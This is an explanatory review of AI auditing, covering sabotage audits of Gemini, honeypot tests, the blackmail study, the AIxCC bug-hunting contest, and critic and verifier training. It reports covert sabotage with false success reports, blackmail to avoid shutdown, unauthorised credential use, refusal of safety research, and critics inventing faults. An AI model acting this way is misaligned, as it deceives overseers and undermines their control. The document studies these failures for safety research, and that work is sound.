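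Training auditors also makes it harder to compare models. *BLOOM-WILT* describes an auditing method in which the auditor revises its approach after seeing its earlier scores. For one small Qwen model, the method raised the average score for encouraging self-harm from 51% to 100%. Across four models and eight behaviours, it also overturned the safety rankings that a simpler auditor had produced. A model may therefore look safer than others only because its auditor searched less well.

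### What the judge counts as a failure

A trained auditor gets as much reward for a judge's mistake as for a real failure, so it will tend to find the judge's mistakes. Transluce ran into this while building a public catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour. Its first judge for self-harm counted "applying ice to skin" as a harmful recommendation. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) write in *WeirdChat* that automated search often exploits such mistakes, especially when real examples are hard to find.

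To close gaps in the judge's rubric, people labelled transcripts from the search, and an AI model rewrote the rubric wherever the judge had disagreed with their labels. They repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the human ones. Chowdhury and colleagues then reran the successful prompts many times and found that some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others in almost all of them.

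Sabotage is harder to judge, because whether an action is legitimate can depend on what the target knew and what its instructions allowed. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, a 2026 study, describes an audit in which Gemini left out a test result that would have triggered a safety threshold. Its reasoning beforehand included the words "This adjudication is critical then!" On a close reading, the instructions allowed Gemini to leave out the result because it was an extreme outlier, and Gemini had disclosed the omission in its report. The study found checking "quite arduous given the high false-positive rate".

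That study ran 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and found no clear sabotage. Half the audits used Petri's ordinary short seeds, and the behaviour flagged in them often resulted from the auditor nudging the target towards sabotage. The other half used detailed plans that fixed the files, the tools and the auditor's role in advance. The behaviour flagged in these audits more often reflected the target's own choices, although the auditor occasionally nudged the target even when the plan prohibited it.

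### Telling the auditor only to watch

Google DeepMind had the same complaint about Petri and built a version called Gram to address it. Gram's 17 scenarios give a coding or research agent some reason to commit sabotage, such as avoiding its own replacement or finishing a task more easily. In the "observe" condition, the auditor is instructed to simulate the setting and watch. In the "red team" condition, it is instructed to try to bring out misbehaviour, much as Petri's auditor does by default.

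In *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of the simulated runs. The rate rose to as much as 8% with the red-teaming auditor, Google DeepMind reports in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. Over 1,000 audits, that is about 25 findings without red-teaming and up to 80 with it. A developer that rewarded auditors for each finding would therefore end up with auditors that push models to misbehave. A raw count does not show how many of the extra failures real users would also cause.

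Gram's researchers traced most of the misbehaviour to two habits, which they group as overeagerness. The first was role-playing. Gemini often recognised that a scene was fictional and then played the rogue AI that the story seemed to require. The second was pursuing a goal past limits that the user had not stated. This is the more obvious danger in real use, where users leave many limits unstated.

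The team also had an AI investigator rebuild some of the scenes in a fixed form and change one detail at a time. In one scene, Gemini committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs while summarising a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced the rate to 0.2%. In general, making scenes more realistic and removing nudges brought sabotage close to zero.

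The original failures matter even if particular wording caused them. Replying to a reader, one of the researchers argued that a model that misbehaves whenever its input contains certain phrases has an alignment problem anyway, because nobody will manage to keep all such phrases out. This is a good reason to fix the weakness, though 6.2% is still a poor estimate of how often Gemini sabotages budget summaries.

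### Honeypots in real code

In computer security, a honeypot is a system that lures attackers so that defenders can study them. Google DeepMind applied the idea to its own models, using coding tasks taken from its safety researchers' working code. In one task, Gemini reviewed a series of changes that included an upgrade to a monitor for detecting scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developer does not want. A model trying to weaken oversight of models like itself could have found an excuse to undo the upgrade. The researchers planted no flaws in the code, and an honest model would have had no reason to tamper with the monitor.

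Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) report in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* that no Gemini model schemed in these tasks without prompting. They then added prompts that encouraged the model to think about its own situation or to pursue goals forcefully. Only two of ten such prompts led to any scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Models sometimes schemed when the prompt gave them a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models.

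The prompted runs also tested the honeypots themselves. A honeypot that never catches anything may be badly built, but these caught Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview when the researchers gave it a reason to scheme. *AutoHoney* describes a way to generate honeypots automatically and place them in production code, which could make such tests less work.

Realism can also hide failures. When Anthropic made Petri's scenes more realistic, several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says this is probably because the temptations now came later, among mundane material, and some models missed them. A lower failure rate can therefore mean that the auditor stopped provoking the target or that the target never noticed the opportunity.

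Artificial scenes can also understate misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a test often behaves better than usual. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code. They then showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from a genuine session, and asked it to pick the genuine one. The judge wrongly picked the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Yet the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, whereas in Gram sabotage had nearly vanished. Researchers therefore have to check the effect of realism separately for each kind of failure.

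### The dispute over contrived scenarios

In July 2025, before Petri's release, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on AI scheming. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Ape researchers had reported striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

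Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in research on AI, where papers relied on a few dramatic transcripts, often lacked control conditions, and used set-ups that led the model towards the result. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. A model that then disables a safeguard may only be following instructions. The critics also objected that such papers blurred the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do.

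A 2025 Anthropic study became the best-known example. A model read emails showing that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it sometimes blackmailed the manager. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, described the method in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. If the model tried to email the chief executive instead, the researchers added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane. They kept removing alternatives until the harmful option was the best one left. Lynch argued that they had never told the model to blackmail anyone, and that it could always have accepted being replaced.

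Justice O'Connor made much the same argument about Keith Jacobson, who could have thrown the government's letters away. The argument works as a claim about responsibility, because the model had a harmless choice and did not take it. But it does not show how often anyone outside a laboratory would close off all the other options.

Other researchers defended the field's methods. Sören Mindermann, who also co-wrote the blackmail study, told Transformer that the criticisms applied less widely than a quick reader might think. The institute itself had credited one 2024 study with a strong control condition in its paper. Some groups also run the comparison the critics wanted. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports tests with a strong push towards a goal and tests without one.

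The rarity of some failures is a better reason to test models under pressure than Lynch's argument about choice. If a model sabotages one job in 10,000, then 160 audits under ordinary conditions will miss it about 98% of the time, but over a million jobs it will sabotage about 100. A developer cannot wait for a failure that could do serious damage to appear in a small sample of normal work.

The institute later accepted this point. It built a more realistic version of Petri and found no sabotage of safety research by three Claude models, although two often refused safety research tasks. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* warns that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when it is confident of succeeding. A key next step, according to the paper, is to search harder for failures while keeping the setting realistic.

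### Whether a failure is possible or likely

An audit can support two different claims. A single transcript can show that a failure is possible, as long as the judge read it correctly and the auditor did not write the crucial step itself. To show that the failure is likely in use, researchers also need to know how often the situation arises:

failure rate in use = sum over situations of (share of sessions in that situation × failure rate in it).

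An audit usually measures the failure rate only in the situations someone chose to test. Three studies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first two using a preview version, show how much the measured rate depends on that choice.

| Study | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues | Tasks in Google's own safety code | No unprompted scheming |
| *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* | 16 simulated scenarios | No clear sabotage in 160 audits |
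| Lynch and colleagues | One scenario, refined partly against this model | Secret sabotage in 11 of 20 runs |

The last result comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). In its scenario, Gemini had worked on a fictional research project for two months and objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project leader had overruled it and restricted its right to post. In the clearest run, Gemini secretly disabled the experiment, reported success and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Only one of the eleven other models did anything covert, in one of 20 runs.

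These results are compatible. If the situation arose once in a million sessions and Gemini handled ten million sessions a day, a 55% failure rate would mean five or six acts of secret sabotage daily, but there would be none if the situation never arose outside the simulation. Lynch and colleagues warn that they were looking for failures and tailored details to the models they were testing. A low rate for another model may therefore only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario most likely to make it fail.

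One way to choose more typical situations is to start from real work. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 public sessions in which people had used a coding agent, and cut each off partway through. An auditor with Gram's "observe" instructions continued the session, and the judge scored only what happened after the cut. In comparisons with other real sessions, a judge picked these audits as the more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits invented from scratch.

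Across 900 such audits of three models, overeagerness was low, averaging 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. But the rates for specific behaviours ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mainly on which behaviour the auditor was steering towards. For example, models used a colleague's login details without permission in 1 to 6% of the sessions that offered them. Using real sessions makes the background typical, but the auditor still chooses the temptation, so even these rates must be combined with how often that temptation arises in real use.

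Lim and Neo also compared the models' behaviour with and without an explicit ban on getting round file protections in the project's instructions. With the ban, two of the models never got round the protections, while the third, Kimi K3, sometimes still did. A model that gets round a protected file without such a ban may have misread what the user wanted, but that excuse is much weaker once the instructions forbid it.

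### Testing auditors on models with known faults

A developer that rewards auditors for findings also needs to know how many of those findings are true. It can check by training models to misbehave in known ways and giving them to an auditor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that they do not disclose when asked.

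Anthropic ran a smaller test in which the auditor assessed three models that would commit sabotage and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent put the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both harmless models. The agent working alone exposed only one saboteur, even though none of the three tried to hide what it was doing.

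Such a test needs the two harmless models because, without them, an auditor that called every model a saboteur would get a perfect score. A developer could use the same mixture in training and deduct points for each false accusation. But the deduction would not prevent provocation unless the developer also counted talking a harmless model into misbehaving as a false accusation.

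## Scoring AI bug-finders in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The defence agency DARPA has scored AI overseers in much this way, with planted faults and a deduction for mistakes. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that find and repair software security flaws without human help. The organisers added flaws to real open-source programs, so they knew many of the right answers in advance. Seven of 42 teams reached the final. DARPA announced the results in August 2025 and awarded the top three teams $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

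### How the final worked

The scored round lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models, and nobody could touch a system once the round began. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by organisers and finalists, reports 48 scored challenges with 63 planted flaws. The challenges came from 24 programs, including curl, which received six of the flaws.

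Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a proof, meaning an input that makes the program crash, earned 2 points, and a patch that removed a flaw without breaking the program earned 6. The organisers also sent out 13 bug reports of the kind that scanning software produces, five of them false. Correctly judging whether a report was true or false earned 1 point. All these values fell steadily to half by the challenge's deadline.

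A system could also bundle findings about the same flaw. Linking a full-value proof to the right patch earned another 4 points, and linking it to a patch for a different flaw lost 4. A link was therefore worth submitting only if it was more likely right than wrong. This follows the reporting rule for cases where the penalty equals the bounty.

### The accuracy multiplier

For each challenge, the organisers added up a team's points and multiplied the total by

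1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by all accurate and inaccurate ones.

| Share of submissions that are accurate (r) | Share of points kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 40% | 87% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 1% | 4% |

The multiplier barely lowers the score for occasional errors, but it removes almost all the points of a system that guesses blindly. If a system submits 100 patches and only one works, it keeps about a quarter of a point out of 6. DARPA wanted to reward accuracy and cancel any gain from brute force.

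A badly designed penalty can make doing nothing attractive. DARPA held the final of an earlier contest for automated systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in 2016. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that one competitor later simulated an entry that never found, patched or attacked anything, and concluded that it would have come third. Under the AI Cyber Challenge's rules, an idle system scored zero, and the multiplier could reduce a team's points but never make them negative.

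### When one more submission pays

Suppose a system already has S points on a challenge and is considering a submission worth v. Let m be the multiplier now, m₁ the multiplier if the submission proves right, and m₀ the multiplier if it proves wrong. With a chance p of being right, submitting raises the expected score when

p(S + v)m₁ + (1 − p)Sm₀ ≥ Sm,

which rearranges to

p ≥ S(m − m₀) / ((S + v)m₁ − Sm₀).

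The threshold is lower than one might expect. The table assumes that every accurate submission on the challenge is worth the same.

| Right so far | Wrong so far | Points kept now | Points kept after one more error | Lowest chance worth submitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 99.99% | 0.07% |
| 9 | 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 94% | 91% | 11% |
| 2 | 8 | 59% | 55% | 7% |

The threshold never rises above about 12%, and it falls again for a system that is mostly wrong, because such a system has few points left to lose. Submissions worth fewer points need a higher chance of being right. For a system with 20 points, five right submissions and five wrong ones, a 6-point patch is worth submitting at an 8% chance, but a 1-point verdict on a bug report needs 28%. Guessing at random between "correct" and "incorrect" is still worthwhile, since the guess has a 50% chance of being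 right.

These figures leave out two risks. An early error also reduces the value of the system's later finds on the same challenge, and an automated system's errors tend to come in batches. If a faulty component submits 30 bad patches on a challenge where the system has five accurate submissions, the system keeps only 46% of its points for that challenge.

### What the finalists found

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Teams had found 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, 12 of which the systems patched.

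The finalists differed greatly in accuracy. The counts below, from Zhang and colleagues, leave out duplicate proofs.

| Team | Final score | Proofs (share accurate) | Patches (share accurate) | Score lost to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 (100%) | 37 (84%) | 0.1% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 31 (90%) | 24 (79%) | 0.3% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 55 (62%) | 63 (32%) | 7.2% |
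| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 35 (80%) | 60 (23%) | 8.1% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 31 (90%) | 11 (100%) | 0.1% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 45 (91%) | 4 (75%) | 0.3% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 (100%) | 3 (33%) | 10.7% |

The multiplier changed the order of only two teams, Theori and Trail of Bits. Theori lost 16.3 points to it and would otherwise have beaten Trail of Bits by 7. Instead, Theori came third and won $1.5 million less than it would have in second place. Trail of Bits (2025) already suspected that the multiplier had decided the order before the data came out.

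Reliability mattered more than accuracy for the rest of the ranking. Theori and Trail of Bits both stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory early on, and from then on its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The rules exempted duplicates, so these proofs did not count as errors, although a volunteer maintainer would have considered that many reports of one bug a problem.

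### How the penalty changed what teams submitted

Teams adapted to what the rules counted as an error. All seven submitted each new proof as soon as they had it, since a duplicate proof could not lower their accuracy. Duplicate patches counted as errors, so four teams wrote software to find the smallest set of patches that would stop every crash they knew of. Shellphish held patches back for at least an hour to choose better among them, although they lost value as it waited.

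A member of 42-b3yond-6ug, lkmidas (2025), recalls in *Two-year Recap* that the final rulings on duplicates and accuracy arrived after the last practice round. The team then built two extra components to filter its patches, so close to the deadline that testing them was "a nightmare". In the final, a bug in how its system submitted patches lost the team most of its patch points. It is unclear whether the bug was in the late components.

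The hardest decision was whether to submit a patch for a suspected flaw without a proof that the flaw existed. Team Atlanta's system could do this, but the team decided against it after long debate and tests on its own benchmark. Theori took more risk, allowing its system up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which relied on interviews with the teams. Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse all delayed their speculative patches, in Lacrosse's case until half an hour before the deadline.

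By Team Atlanta's count, Theori got three correct patches this way. Those patches could have earned at most 18 points, while Theori lost 16.3 points to errors of all kinds. Since many of those errors were failed proofs, speculation may well have gained Theori more points than it lost. Zhang and colleagues trace Theori's low accuracy mostly to bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, which suggests poor control over batches of patches more than a bad policy on individual ones.

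Most teams were more cautious than the scoring formula required. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's technical report, says that false submissions "significantly degrade the overall score", although a team that was wrong half the time would have lost only 6% of its score. Caution still made sense because a team could not step in to stop a runaway component, and because wrong bundles carried a much harsher penalty than the multiplier.

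The scoring also gave teams a reason to check suspected bugs before reporting them, a step bug hunters skip when false reports carry no penalty. One scanner Theori used was wrong roughly 99.9% of the time (Theori, 2025). Theori's system therefore had a language model rate each suspected bug, for about a tenth of a cent. At most the top 20% went on to a second model, which read the surrounding code at a cost of about 50 cents per bug. A third model then tried to build an input that crashed the program, so a human reviewer would have seen only the bugs that passed all three stages.

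### Why the scoring was workable

The organisers could punish errors fairly because they had defined a flaw as something a machine could check. Under the rules, a flaw was anything that let an input crash the program when run through one of the supplied test harnesses, small programs that feed data into the software. The organisers judged each proof by running it. Nobody had to decide whether a crash was dangerous, and every proof had the same maximum value, so teams gained nothing by exaggerating severity. Curl's maintainers would have rejected some of these crashes as ordinary bugs.

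Provoking failures was also difficult because the organisers supplied the code. A proof that exposed a fault in the harness instead of the program earned no points.

Planting flaws let the organisers count what the systems missed, which a crash test cannot show. Neither curl nor Google knows how many flaws remain unreported in its software, so neither can calculate the recall of its bug hunters. The organisers knew that nine of their 63 flaws had been missed by every system. The five false bug reports, like the harmless models in Anthropic's test of its auditor, guarded against systems that flagged everything.

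But the recall figure applies only to flaws like the planted ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on varied inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 without any AI. A few of the planted flaws were artificial backdoors labelled with the word "flag". We can't calculate a recall rate from the 25 unplanted flaws, because nobody knows how many others the programs contained.

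Planting flaws also creates a shortcut, because a system could compare the altered program with the public original and report whatever had changed. In its rules, DARPA threatened to disqualify teams that did this or tried to recognise the organisers' coding style. A developer that inserts bugs to train an AI critic has the same problem, but threatening to disqualify the critic would not solve it, so the developer has to make the inserted bugs hard to tell from natural ones.

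Patches were harder to judge than proofs. The organisers built each patched program, ran its functional tests and then ran every input known to trigger the flaw, including those that rival teams had found. This gave teams a reason to expose rivals' weak patches, and Trail of Bits looked for proofs that might break them. But when Zhang and colleagues tried two simple AI patching tools on the planted flaws, experts rejected 46 of the 110 patches that passed every automatic check. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Because automatic checks could miss such faults, the contest's rules allowed for human review after the round.

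### What the teams may have held back

Teams most clearly lost points on their verdicts for the 13 bug reports. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits accepted a report only if they had a proof that matched it and otherwise gave no answer, so they could never identify a false report. Trail of Bits gave one verdict and earned 1 point, while 42-b3yond-6ug answered all 13, got ten right and earned 9.7. Even a random guess was usually worth submitting, so Trail of Bits lost points by not answering. It also gave no warning when a report was probably false, which a maintainer would want.

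Some systems also threw away valid proofs. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run. The organisers ran proofs up to 100 times, but systems that tested their proofs once got no crash and discarded them. The penalty encouraged systems to check proofs before submitting them, but a check stricter than the principal's own loses true findings.

A patch counted as an error unless it fixed a flaw that the organisers had planted or that some team had proved, so a system's accuracy fell if it repaired a genuine flaw that nobody had managed to trigger. Some of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's rejected patches may have fixed such flaws. The organisers had little choice, because without a crash they could not easily tell such a repair from a pointless edit, but the rule discouraged teams from reporting flaws that are easy to see in the code and hard to demonstrate.

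Nobody has measured how many correct patches the teams withheld. Zhang and colleagues note that the contest's logs were mainly for monitoring and scoring and seldom show why a system acted as it did. The organisers of a future contest could measure this by requiring systems to record every patch they decide not to submit, then grading those patches afterwards without counting them towards the score.

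## AI critics and monitors trained to find faults

DARPA's organisers could test a finding by running it, but many faults that developers want AI to catch, such as a gap in a mathematical argument or a flattering but wrong answer, have no such test. Developers therefore train models called critics, which read another model's work and describe what is wrong with it. They also use monitors, which usually give only a verdict on whether the work shows misbehaviour. Both can help human reviewers, but developers also use their verdicts to reward and penalise other models in training, so a false finding can change how those models behave.

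### How a reward can favour false findings

To train a critic by reinforcement learning, developers have it write several critiques of the same piece of work, and they score each one. The critic learns whatever habits the scoring rule rewards, which may not be the ones the developers wanted.

Rewarding a critic for every fault it reports would teach it to flag everything. Developers can instead have people rate the critiques, but a rater who cannot follow an obscure complaint may give it credit for sounding expert. Developers can also compare the critic's verdict with a known answer. This check is easy and objective, but it ignores the critic's reasons, so a critic that correctly calls a program faulty gets credit even if the bug it describes doesn't exist.

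The share of training examples that contain faults also matters. If 90% of the training programs contain a bug, a critic that always reports one is right 90% of the time. In ordinary use, where perhaps 5% of programs contain a bug, the same critic would be wrong 95% of the time.

### Mistakes that critics make without a reward

Language models invent faults even when nobody has rewarded them for finding any. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to criticise a statistical model of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses. Radon levels in the data depended on uranium levels and on whether the measurement was taken in the basement or on the first floor, but the statistical model left out the floor. The researchers also added two irrelevant columns to the data, labelled "county" and "soil". The critic mostly recommended generic extensions, and when another AI system revised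 the statistical model on its advice, the revision often included every available column.

Li and colleagues then required the critic to write each complaint as a short program that calculates a statistic, such as the difference in radon between floors. The system ran the program on the real data and on data simulated from the statistical model, and kept the complaint only if the real result would be very unlikely under that model. Five of the 20 complaints passed this test. Four correctly identified the missing floor variable, and the fifth described a real weakness without locating its cause.

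The system also requires stronger evidence for each complaint when the critic makes more of them. Otherwise, if each of 20 baseless complaints had a 1% chance of passing the test by luck, there would be an 18% chance that at least one would pass.

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors and found similar mistakes. Their 3,010 samples came in pairs that answered the same request, one containing misbehaviour and the other acceptable. The misbehaviour ranged from insecure code to fabricated references. They calculated each monitor's miss rate (the share of bad samples it passed, or one minus recall) and false alarm rate.

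The monitors' miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, and the correlation between the two rates was −0.54. On the fitted trend line, the false alarm rate rose by about four percentage points for every ten-point drop in the miss rate, but some models did better than others on both measures.

Requiring the monitors to quote evidence did not reliably help. For violations of safety rules and permissions, it reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that this encouraged monitors to read too much into easily quoted text. A quotation can prove that the words are there without proving misbehaviour, so it is much weaker evidence than the statistical tests in *CriticAL*.

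### CriticGPT and the bonus for longer critiques

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote down what they had done. They were asked to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, including one based on their own notes. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward for CriticGPT.

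The inserted bugs gave raters something definite to look for. Raters agreed with each other less often on unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code performed much worse. But a rater's notes covered only the inserted bug, so the rater had to work out whether a critique's other complaints were true. Raters also tended to score their own critiques more generously than independent raters did.

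CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than they did. People working with CriticGPT made fewer false or trivial complaints than the model alone, but more than people working unaided.

The training does not seem to have caused these false findings, because ordinary ChatGPT produced even more of them. For a closer comparison, McAleese and colleagues trained another version of ChatGPT with about as much computing as CriticGPT. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on code with naturally occurring bugs. That is consistent with the reward, since raters were told to prefer accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that reviewers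 preferred CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because CriticGPT invented fewer problems. The paper's abstract, however, gives the 63% figure for a comparison with human critiques.

OpenAI then added something very close to pay per finding. Instead of using the first critique CriticGPT wrote, a search procedure sampled 28 candidates and chose the one with the highest value of

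reward model's score + bonus × number of highlighted passages.

Each highlighted passage comes with a complaint, so the bonus raises a critique's score for every complaint, whether or not it is true. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and highlights two passages, while a longer one scores 1.4 and highlights five. Without a bonus, the procedure picks the shorter critique. Adding 0.3 per passage brings the totals to 2.6 and 2.9, so it picks the longer one.

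A larger bonus produced critiques that covered more of the real problems but also made more false or trivial claims. The critic and the reward model stayed the same at every setting, so the bonus caused the change. This is unusually direct evidence that rewarding findings increases false ones. But the bonus only affected which critiques the procedure selected. Training a critic on the same bonus could have a larger effect, because the critic could learn to write critiques it would not otherwise have produced.

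McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting was best for their goal of producing better training data for ChatGPT. Testing each setting would have required collecting a separate dataset and training a model on it, which was too expensive.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In the other 76%, the reported problem was either unreal or too small to matter much. Second reviewers who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers. CriticGPT therefore seems to have found many flaws that people had overlooked, although some reviewers may have accepted a plausible complaint too readily.

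### DeepSeekMath-V2 and checking the checker

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran into the weakness of rewarding only the verdict when it trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, call this model the verifier. Mathematicians graded sample proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier had to describe any problems it found and then give its own grade. If its grade was s′ and the mathematicians' grade was s, its reward was

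R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|).

R_format was 1 if the response contained the required parts and 0 otherwise. The rest of the formula rewarded agreement with the mathematicians, and no part of the formula depended on whether the problems existed.

Suppose a proof deserves a grade of 0 because its seventh step divides by a number that could be zero. A verifier that instead objects to the third step, which is sound, still earns the full reward if it grades the proof 0. Shao and colleagues called this a critical vulnerability because people could not trust such a verifier.

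They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the first one's work. Mathematicians read a set of the verifier's analyses and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the problems it described were real and justified its grade. The meta-verifier learned to predict these scores. Shao and colleagues then continued training the verifier with the reward

R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta,

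where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. The table compares the two rewards for a proof that deserves 0, assuming that the response has the right format and the meta-verifier judges it correctly.

| Verifier's response | First reward | Reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 0, real flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Grade 0, invented flaw | 1 | 0 |
| Grade 0.5, partly justified (R_meta = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
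| Grade 1, no flaw reported | 0 | 0 |

The meta-verifier will make mistakes, but it can still remove most of the incentive to invent flaws. Suppose every proof deserves either 0 or 1, and the verifier thinks there is a probability f that a proof is wrong but cannot find the error. Grading it 1 earns 1 − f on average. Inventing a fatal flaw earns f × q, where q is the chance that the meta-verifier accepts the invention. So inventing a flaw pays when

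f > 1 / (1 + q).

Under the first reward, nobody checked whether the flaws were real, so q was effectively 1 and inventing a flaw raised the verifier's expected reward whenever the proof was more likely wrong than right. If the meta-verifier catches nine inventions in ten, inventing a flaw helps only if the verifier puts the chance that the proof is wrong at 91% or more. A verifier that puts the chance at 95% but cannot find the error still gets a higher reward on average by inventing one.

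After the change, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its grades stayed as accurate as before. If each analysis scored 0, 0.5 or 1, the share that fell short of full marks dropped from 15–30% to 4–8%. Not all of the analyses that lost marks contained invented flaws, since an analysis could also lose marks for describing a real problem that did not justify the grade.

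The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the meta-verifier produced the quality scores. The verifier had just been trained to get high scores from this same model, so it may partly have learned what the meta-verifier scores highly. Mathematicians' scores of the new analyses would have been a better test.

DeepSeek's competition results provide some independent evidence that its verifier did not often invent flaws. For hard problems, the final model kept revising proofs until one passed all 64 of its own checks or it ran out of attempts. Mathematicians then judged the best proofs and found complete solutions to 11 of the 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. All 11 solutions had passed all 64 checks. If each check had an independent 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a correct proof, fewer than 4% of correct proofs would pass all 64. This does not establish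 the false alarm rate, because the search tried many proofs and favoured those that drew few complaints, but a verifier that often invented flaws would have been unlikely to pass any proof 64 times.

DeepSeek eventually used the two kinds of check to label new training proofs without human graders. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the system accepted a reported problem only if most of several meta-checks confirmed it. It gave the proof a low grade only if enough analyses were confirmed in this way. Suppose the system makes 64 analyses of a correct proof, and each has a 0.5% chance of inventing a flaw that the meta-checks then confirm. There is a 27% chance that at least one analysis does this, but only a 4% chance that two or more do. Requiring two confirmed analyses therefore prevents most of the wrong labels. It helps much less if the models tend to repeat the same mistake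 across checks.

Shao and colleagues also had to correct the opposite bias. When they asked the model that wrote the proofs to assess its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore based 24% of its reward on the accuracy of its self-assessment. A worthless proof then earned 0.24 if the model assessed it accurately and nothing if the model claimed it was perfect.

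### Separating the reward's effect from ordinary error

To find out whether a reward causes false findings, researchers need to train the same model with and without it, then test both versions on work that includes faultless examples. Shao and colleagues' comparison shows the effect of adding the meta-verifier's score, but not whether the first reward made the verifier invent more flaws than before or merely failed to reduce the number it already invented.

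*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) comes closer to the comparison needed. It describes a model that solves mathematical problems and criticises its own steps as it works. Before reinforcement learning, the model marked only 4% of its answers as wrong, when 27% were. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and proper format did little to change this. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised the share of faulty steps that the model caught from 31.6% to 57.3%.

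False alarms probably rose too. The model's F1 score in the study rose from 46.4% to 67.4%. If this is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty steps and on sound ones, as is common in such tests, its false alarm rate rose from about 13% to 18%. If one step in ten were faulty, the share of its flags that were correct would still have risen slightly, from about 22% to 26%. These figures also depend on another model, GPT-5-mini, which labeled the steps as faulty or sound.

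That study rewarded being right, so it does not show what would happen if a critic earned a point for every fault it reported. None of these studies trained a critic that way and compared it with an otherwise identical one. CriticGPT's search bonus comes closest, but it did not change the critic itself.

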